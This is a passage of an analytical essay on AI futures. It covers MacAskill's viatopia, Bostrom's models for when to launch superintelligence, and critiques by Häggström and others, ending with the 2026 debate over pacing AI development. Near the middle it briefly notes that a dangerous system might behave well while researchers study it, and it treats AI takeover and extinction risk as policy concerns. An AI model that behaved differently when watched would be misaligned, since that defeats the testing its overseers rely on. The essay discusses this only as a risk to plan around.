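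Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, would rather keep the word "utopia" than replace it. *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide which transformations they want from AGI. The essay was published in September by the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, which says its essays aren't Google's official view. Cave calls his utopianism pragmatic and bases it on humility and hope. He wants to learn from the turmoil of the twentieth century and use AGI to help establish the conditions in which people can flourish. In practice this may not be far from viatopia, since both are about conditions. The remaining disagreement is partly about motivation, because few people would campaign for an intermediate stage. McManus, reviewing a new book in defence of utopias, praises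 a similar attitude, which he describes as "hope without guarantees".

### Objections to viatopia

One commenter on MacAskill's essay pointed out that people who prefer piecemeal reform also want abundance, knowledge and peace, and asked for an example where aiming at viatopia would lead to different actions. Space settlement may be one. If a company claimed a thousand empty star systems, nobody would suffer, so a government looking for the most urgent evil would have no reason to intervene, but a government aiming at viatopia would, because the claim might last for ever and close off other futures.

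Another example is the character of AI systems. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill says that shaping it is like choosing the personality of the world's entire workforce, including the advisers to heads of state. He wants something between an AI that obeys like a hammer and one that only pursues its own goals, with a mild tendency to help users reflect and consider other people. Wiblin objects that many people find it creepy to use a machine that is trying to improve them. MacAskill answers that AI should have broad and uncontroversial good intentions without promoting any particular moral view. That may be hard, since people disagree about what is uncontroversial.

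So viatopia does have some content, but Berlin's argument then applies to it, because the items on MacAskill's list conflict. Keeping catastrophic risk very low might require surveillance that makes people afraid to question the prevailing values. Better technology brings abundance, but it also means somebody could lock in a regime sooner. If a society can easily change its institutions, so can a demagogue, and making them hard to change is itself a form of lock-in. MacAskill accepts some lock-in. He compares viatopia to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which fixed a way of making decisions and left most of the decisions to later generations. The comparison also shows the danger of lock-in, which he may not have intended, because the delegates' process protected slavery, and it took a civil war to end it.

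Keeping options open has drawbacks too. People would die of diseases that a faster-moving society might have cured, and a society that rules out very little has to keep some terrible options available. Popper complained that utopians sacrifice living people to a distant future, and somebody who spent her whole life at the way station could make the same complaint. Hers would be weaker than a Soviet peasant's, because a safe, rich society where people can speak freely would be a good place to live even if it never led anywhere better.

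The commenter who had asked for an example also suggested leaving the steering to markets. Governments would prevent monopolies, including one on superintelligence, and tax companies for the damage they do to others. The best future would then emerge without anyone having to define it. He said that theorems in economics show that markets without such failures maximise social welfare. Another commenter pointed out that one of the theorems proves only that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off, which can be true when one person owns everything and eight billion are miserable. The other shows that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including a fair one, but only if the government first redistributes wealth, perhaps on a huge scale. The first commenter agreed that redistribution was necessary and said he had meant to include it.

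Even with redistribution, markets respond only to those who can pay. Digital minds owned by a company can't pay for better treatment, and neither can people who haven't been born. A government could act for them by taxing or banning what harms them, but it would first have to decide what they were owed, and markets were supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

The commenter who favoured markets also proposed cultural evolution. Many kinds of civilisation would exist side by side, new ones would keep appearing, and the rules would favour those whose members lived well, so that welfare rose over time. Without such rules, selection would favour the civilisations best at spreading, which might be those that copied their digital citizens fastest and gave them the least. These rules would be hard to apply, because someone would have to measure welfare across all the civilisations and have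 the power to hold back those that spread fastest.

Both alternatives, like viatopia, therefore need some kind of authority. Some people who worry about extinction would prefer to concentrate power for a while, because having one group that could destroy the world seems safer than having a hundred. MacAskill told Wiblin that he rejects this view, though he doesn't consider it insane. He thinks any single ruler probably has mistaken values, and that people who gain total power, such as Stalin, Hitler and Mao, are often much worse than average. They also stop meeting equals who tell them when they are wrong.

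He would rather see a coalition of democracies build superintelligence than the United States alone, because one country might well turn authoritarian but several are unlikely to do so together. A coalition is probably safer, but how much safer depends on who controls the data centres. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five members independently has a 20% chance of turning authoritarian. The chance that all five do is about 0.03%. But three could be enough to take over the coalition, since they would have a majority, and the chance that at least three turn authoritarian is about 6%. If one member had all the data centres, the risk might still be close to 20%. The members would also be using the same AI, so whatever corrupted one government might corrupt the rest.

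It is also unclear whether people could agree to any of this. A reader of Forethought's newsletter replied to MacAskill that if humanity were capable of a productive discussion about where to go, it would already have had one, and that hoping for a useful consensus is itself utopian. This seems too pessimistic, since the delegates to the American Constitutional Convention disagreed bitterly and still produced a constitution, although there were only 55 of them. Another reader was concerned that most visions of life after AGI, good or bad, come from the heads of the leading AI companies, and wanted to hear more from politicians and the public. MacAskill and Wiblin note that a handful of people inside those companies are already deciding how AI systems behave towards everyone else.

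## How the hoped-for outcome is weighed against near-term risk

The people who decide how AI systems behave also have to decide how soon to build more powerful ones. Suppose a government could launch a superintelligence today with a 20% chance that it would kill everyone, or do ten years of safety research first and reduce that chance to 10%. A successful launch would end disease and ageing and lead to a solved world. But people would keep dying during the ten years of research, including many whom a successful launch today would have saved.

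Philosophers and economists have built simple models of such choices. Even with the same odds, the models lead to different decisions because they include different people and benefits.

### Ten years out of a billion

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated what humanity loses by developing technology slowly. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion stars. If each supported ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once. He estimated that humanity loses about a hundred trillion potential lives for each second it delays settling the supercluster.

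Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety first despite this apparent reason to hurry, because the galaxies will last for billions of years. Even if they lasted for only one billion, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of that time. The government in the example should therefore wait, since it would give up ten years out of a billion to lower the risk by ten percentage points. On these numbers, it should wait even if the research took a million years.

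This assumes that nothing else destroys civilisation in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the one-off danger of a launch against the dangers of waiting. Waiting makes sense only while research improves the odds of a safe launch faster than other threats reduce the odds of surviving until then. For the government, launching now would be the better choice only if the risk from those threats exceeded about 1.2% a year. That would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe within a century, far higher than most estimates.

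A more serious doubt is whether people who may never exist should count as much as people who already do. For example, a woman with two years to live would not benefit from people settling a galaxy ten million years from now.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom noted in 2003 that anyone who counts only existing people has more reason to hurry, since those people have to live long enough to benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he calculates how much more and compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, and that 170,000 people currently die each day.

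Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. If the same share of people, m, die each year, the average person has 1/m years left. He puts remaining life expectancy without superintelligence at 40 years, so the death rate in that case, m0, is 1/40, or 2.5% a year. He supposes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. The death rate after launch, m1, is then roughly 1/1,400, and life expectancy is about 1,400 years.

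Now multiply the years by their quality, q0 before the launch and q1 after it. Never launching gives people q0/m0 on average. Launching with a risk x of killing everyone gives them (1 − x)·q1/m1. Launching is therefore better for them if

(1 − x)·q1/m1 > q0/m0

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

If life after a launch is exactly as good as life now, the highest acceptable risk of death is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. By this calculation, people gain from a launch even if it has a 95% chance of killing them.

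### When the argument about meaning changes the decision

The formula includes the quality of life after launch, so it can show how much the acceptable risk depends on whether a solved world would be good to live in. Bostrom's own tables cover only lives as good as today's or better, but the formula also works for worse ones. The table gives the highest risk at which launching would still help people on average.

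| Life afterwards, compared with now | 60 years of it | 200 years of it | 1,400 years of it | 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as good | 67% | 90% | 98.6% | 72% |
| As good | 33% | 80% | 97% | 44% |
| Half as good | None | 60% | 94% | None |
| A tenth as good | None | None | 71% | None |

"None" means that even a perfectly safe launch would leave people worse off.

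Someone who accepts the purpose argument might think that a life without useful effort would be half as good as her present one. If she expects to live for 1,400 years, these doubts about meaning hardly matter, lowering the highest risk she would accept only from 97% to 94%. She would turn down a safe launch only if she thought a year in a solved world was worth less than a 35th of a year now. But if she expects AI to add only 20 years to the usual 40, she would accept a one-in-three risk without these doubts and no risk with them.

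The last column is for people who value a year of life less the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts for half as much as one today, and most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing. (In the formula, this adds 0.03 to both death rates.) Halving the quality of life is then enough to rule out a launch, however long people would live. So the debate about meaning can determine whether to launch for anyone who expects modest medical progress or cares far more about the next few decades than about the centuries after them, which probably includes a lot of people.

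### How long to wait

The government in the example can also launch later. To find the best moment, Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p0 and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances. The wait that gives people the longest lives on average is then

t = (1/r) · ln(p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1))

or no wait at all if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105 and the best wait is only eight months. A year of waiting would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and each would lose an 80% chance of a very long life, which also comes to 2 points.

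These are some of the best waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

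Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research is slow but still useful. A long wait is unnecessary if research works very quickly, and there is little point in waiting if it hardly works.

The best time to launch can still carry a high risk. In a fuller version of the model, people discount the future, get less from each extra year, and expect life to become twice as good. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, they should launch when it reaches about 21%, whether it started at 50% or 99%.

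The refinements also change the answer considerably. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the simplest model is to launch at once. Discounting raises the best wait to 29 years, a doubling of quality of life brings it back to zero, and diminishing returns to long life make it about four years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

Bostrom's method also overstates how many people would die during a delay. It assumes a steady death rate of 2.5% a year because people have 40 years left on average, and that rate would kill 22% of today's population within ten years. At 170,000 deaths a day, the true figure is about 8%, because most people will die old rather than in the next few years. With the 2.5% rate, launching now gives people 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years on average and waiting ten years gives them about 990, so the government should launch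 now. With the lower death rate, waiting gives them about 1,170 years, so the government should wait. The surgery comparison still holds, but the case for very short delays looks much weaker.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's practical advice is more about when to wait than how long. Until AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once it exists, they can study AGI itself in confinement and even get its help. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first four months or so after AGI arrives, then by 25% over the following year, and much more slowly after that. Those first sixteen months would nearly halve the risk. At 5% a year, the same reduction would take almost 13 years.

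If that is right, it makes sense to reach AGI quickly and then pause before releasing it widely, typically for some months or a few years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is 20 years away and the starting risk is 50%. If people could speed up its development as much as they liked, their best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for sixteen months.

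But the argument depends heavily on the assumption that safety research would advance rapidly during the pause. A dangerous system might behave well while researchers studied it. A company with a finished AGI and a rival a few weeks behind would also find it hard to delay deployment. AI companies already have commercial reasons to develop AGI quickly, so they could easily follow that part of the advice and ignore the call to pause before deploying it.

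Bostrom models tests that give imperfect information about how dangerous a system is. In one scenario, letting the launch date depend on the results delays the launch by about 18 months on average and lowers the risk from 15% to 11.5%. He adds that tests are of little use unless the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

The best date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer launch, but an 85-year-old probably doesn't. The sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date. Someone who believes that 70 years make a full life would favour a later one, because the old would gain little from a launch and the young would risk missing their 70 years. Bostrom replies by citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them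 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, so they evidently didn't feel they had lived long enough.

### If AI brought only money

The high limits in Bostrom's tables come from longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, the economist who studies weak links, looked at what extra income alone would justify. In his model, a society chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has the same small chance of causing extinction each year.

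Suppose that incomes grow by 10% a year while the AI runs, the yearly risk of human extinction is 1%, and people value a year of life at six times what they spend in a year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, the society should run the AI for 40 years. People will be 55 times richer if they survive, but there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached about 4%.

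The answer therefore depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Bostrom points out that in Jones's model people would accept much more risk if the AI also lowered death rates. Post-scarcity is a poor reason for a rich country to risk extinction, and a cure for ageing is a considerably better one. Someone who is hungry now might reasonably value the extra money more.

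### Who is left out of the sum

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent", although he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have influenced him most. He is dismayed that a philosopher who did so much to make people care about future generations has left them out. Bostrom acknowledges the omission and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, but Häggström thinks he is still responsible for what he chooses to publish first, because policymakers may read it as advice.

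In the comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He sees it as one part of a more plausible mixture of views, and thinks philosophers can make progress by analysing the parts separately. This is a normal method in philosophy, but the choice of view largely determines the answer, as his own two papers show, so a reader who misses that choice will misunderstand the result.

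One commenter pointed out that the reasoning works badly for earlier generations. Suppose people in 1500 had found an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing everyone. Drinking it would have raised their life expectancy, but we are presumably glad they had no such elixir.

Even slight concern for later generations changes the advice a lot. If people would give up a tenth of their expected years for their descendants, they could wait almost 11 years before launching instead of eight months. This assumes a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and the death rate Bostrom uses. The risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

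Bostrom also notes in a footnote that x can represent the share of the population expected to die. The formula therefore treats a 97% chance of losing everyone the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second bargain, and the first is worse for anyone who cares about the future, since it would probably leave no one to have children. Bostrom answers that the formula shows only when life expectancy rises, and that he never meant it to show which risks are acceptable.

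Häggström also objects that the models measure people's wellbeing and ignore most of their preferences. Many people want their grandchildren to have a world to live in, or simply don't want to bet their lives on a machine. He expects that an ordinary person would think it mad to be asked whether they would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. This is a guess, and people's answers might vary with their age and health.

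Häggström's main demand is for consent. Bostrom's heart patient can refuse the operation, but a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everybody. Häggström concedes that requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population instead. Bostrom told a commenter that his analysis could inform the choice, whoever ends up making it, which is true but leaves open who should make it. Consent is a problem for both sides, because a majority that voted to wait would impose that decision on dying people who wanted to take the chance.

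Critics have also complained that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, and Bostrom accepts that it is only an illustration. Raising it makes surprisingly little difference. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait drops only from eight months to five if people would live for a million years. By then, almost all that matters is the chance of reaching the new era at all. Lowering the figure matters much more:

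| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Best wait |
| --- | --- |
| 60 years | Almost 11 years |
| 200 years | 2.5 years |
| 1,400 years | 8 months |
| 1,000,000 years | 5 months |

An average also doesn't show who gets the extra years. If a tenth of people lived for 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the average would be 176 and the limit on risk would be 77%. Nine in ten people would face a 77% chance of death for no gain. And if a launch put a tyrant in charge forever, the quality of life might fall below zero, and a longer life would then be worse than a shorter one.

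Finally, superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Bostrom agrees that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90%, a 50-year delay in launching superintelligence might make sense, since most of them would still be alive to benefit. He treats this as a special case and doesn't estimate how likely it is. A reader who is optimistic about ordinary medicine should therefore favour a longer delay than his main tables suggest.

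### Surviving and Flourishing

The sums so far have mostly treated any launch that doesn't kill everyone as a success. MacAskill's model separates staying alive from making good use of the future. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives it as

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S, or Surviving, is the chance of getting through this century without something that fixes the future's value near zero, meaning no further from zero than a thousandth of the best feasible future's value. F, or Flourishing, is the average value of the future if we survive in this sense. The formula leaves out a factor for surviving later centuries, on the assumption that nothing we do now can change it.

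MacAskill illustrates the model with an S of 80% and an F of 10%, which is close to his own view, since he thinks even happy societies are likely to miss most of what is possible. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much expected value as removing all survival risk.

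For the government, waiting ten years would raise the expected value from 8% to 9% if F stayed at 10%. But what people did in those ten years could change F, and that could matter more than halving the risk. If enforcing the delay strengthened an authoritarian regime and F fell to 8%, the expected value would be 7.2%, and the delay would have done harm. If people used the time to build better institutions and F rose to 12%, the expected value would be 10.8%.

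The comparison depends heavily on the starting figures. With an S of 65% and an F of 50%, poor flourishing is only about twice as big a problem as not surviving, while with 99% and 1% it is almost 10,000 times as big. A subtler reason to favour Flourishing is that a world that needs saving is probably badly run in other ways.

In a worked example from Forethought, our world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that this is the badly run world. The average F in the worlds that people save is therefore 1.9% rather than 10%, so saving them is worth about a fifth as much as it first appeared.

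MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his approach is that people may not be able to raise F. One country or company can stockpile masks against a pandemic or pay for alignment research, but fair rules for digital minds or distant galaxies would need laws and probably treaties, which many people would have selfish reasons to oppose. Some of the problems are also so far off that work done today may prove irrelevant, or better-informed people with AI assistants may redo it. And if AGI arrives within three years, a new field of research may not have time to achieve much.

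Forethought replies that work on the risk of an AI takeover looked just as hopeless in its early days, when there was almost nowhere to do it. Researchers made progress by studying small versions of the problem in existing systems, and they could do the same here. For example, governments will soon have to make rules about asteroid mining, and these may set a precedent for how they share out the stars. This gives some reason to think people can build such a field, but it is less clear that they could tell whether it was succeeding. Engineers can at least test whether an AI system deceives them, but nobody has a test for whether F has risen from 10% to 11%.

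Flourishing gets far less attention than survival, and Forethought expects that to continue. The American government values a citizen's life at about $10 million when it weighs safety rules. At that value, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. There is no comparable unmet demand for using other solar systems well.

Forethought roughly guesses that poor flourishing is about 100 times as big a problem as not surviving and 10 to 100 times as neglected, but 10 to 100 times harder to do anything about. The last two factors roughly cancel out, which would make work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable as work on survival. Forethought concludes only that the two deserve similar priority. That caution seems wise, given how little anyone knows about how much harder it is to improve flourishing.

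On a person-affecting view, F matters mainly where it affects the long lives of people alive today, such as whether they end up under a dictator.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

Early in 2026, Häggström criticised Dario Amodei alongside Bostrom, pointing to an essay by Amodei that ends "We have no time to lose." Häggström feared that Amodei might launch a superintelligence without asking anyone's permission. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among those who backed him.

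In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls for outside tests, evaluators inside the companies, and a government with the power to block risky training. He also suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. His position is close to Bostrom's advice to do the waiting late, once researchers have the powerful system.

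By a rough estimate, such a wait could be worthwhile even for people alive today. If it delayed a successful superintelligence by 90 days, about 15 million people would die in the meantime. But if the risk of killing everyone started at 20% and fell as fast as Bostrom assumes for the first months after AGI arrives, it would be about 15% by the end of the wait. That drop would save roughly 400 million people on average. If the risk fell by only 5% a year, the wait would save about 20 million people on average, not many more than would die during it. So a short pause is well worth it if researchers learn a lot during it, but nearly pointless if the company merely lets the time run out.

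Yudkowsky and Soares go much further than this and want a worldwide ban on advanced AI with no end date, because they consider disaster almost certain. If disaster is that likely, even the model that counts only existing people supports a long ban. In the simplest version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with a starting risk of 99%, it is best to wait about 35 years if the risk falls by 1% a year, and never to launch if it doesn't fall. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is therefore about how likely disaster is, and would remain even if they agreed about how much future people count.

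Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Companies might move to countries with laxer rules. An exemption for national security might push the work into the military, and the system for enforcing a worldwide ban might become a tool of oppression. If chips kept improving during the pause, AI might advance more explosively once the pause ended. He is most comfortable with a leading company slowing down voluntarily, but he notes that leads are now only a few months long. He also sees some promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the data centres are idle. The letter's signatories asked for tools that could make such a deal possible.

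David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. If he is right, the plan could raise MacAskill's S and lower his F, by helping a few companies keep control of the most powerful technology. Outside testing and a government veto would limit that control, though they would also give the government more power over AI.

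Häggström wants a majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence, and neither the letter nor Amodei's plan would meet that condition. In the letter, employees of AI companies asked one government for help, but about 96% of the people who would share the risk live in other countries.
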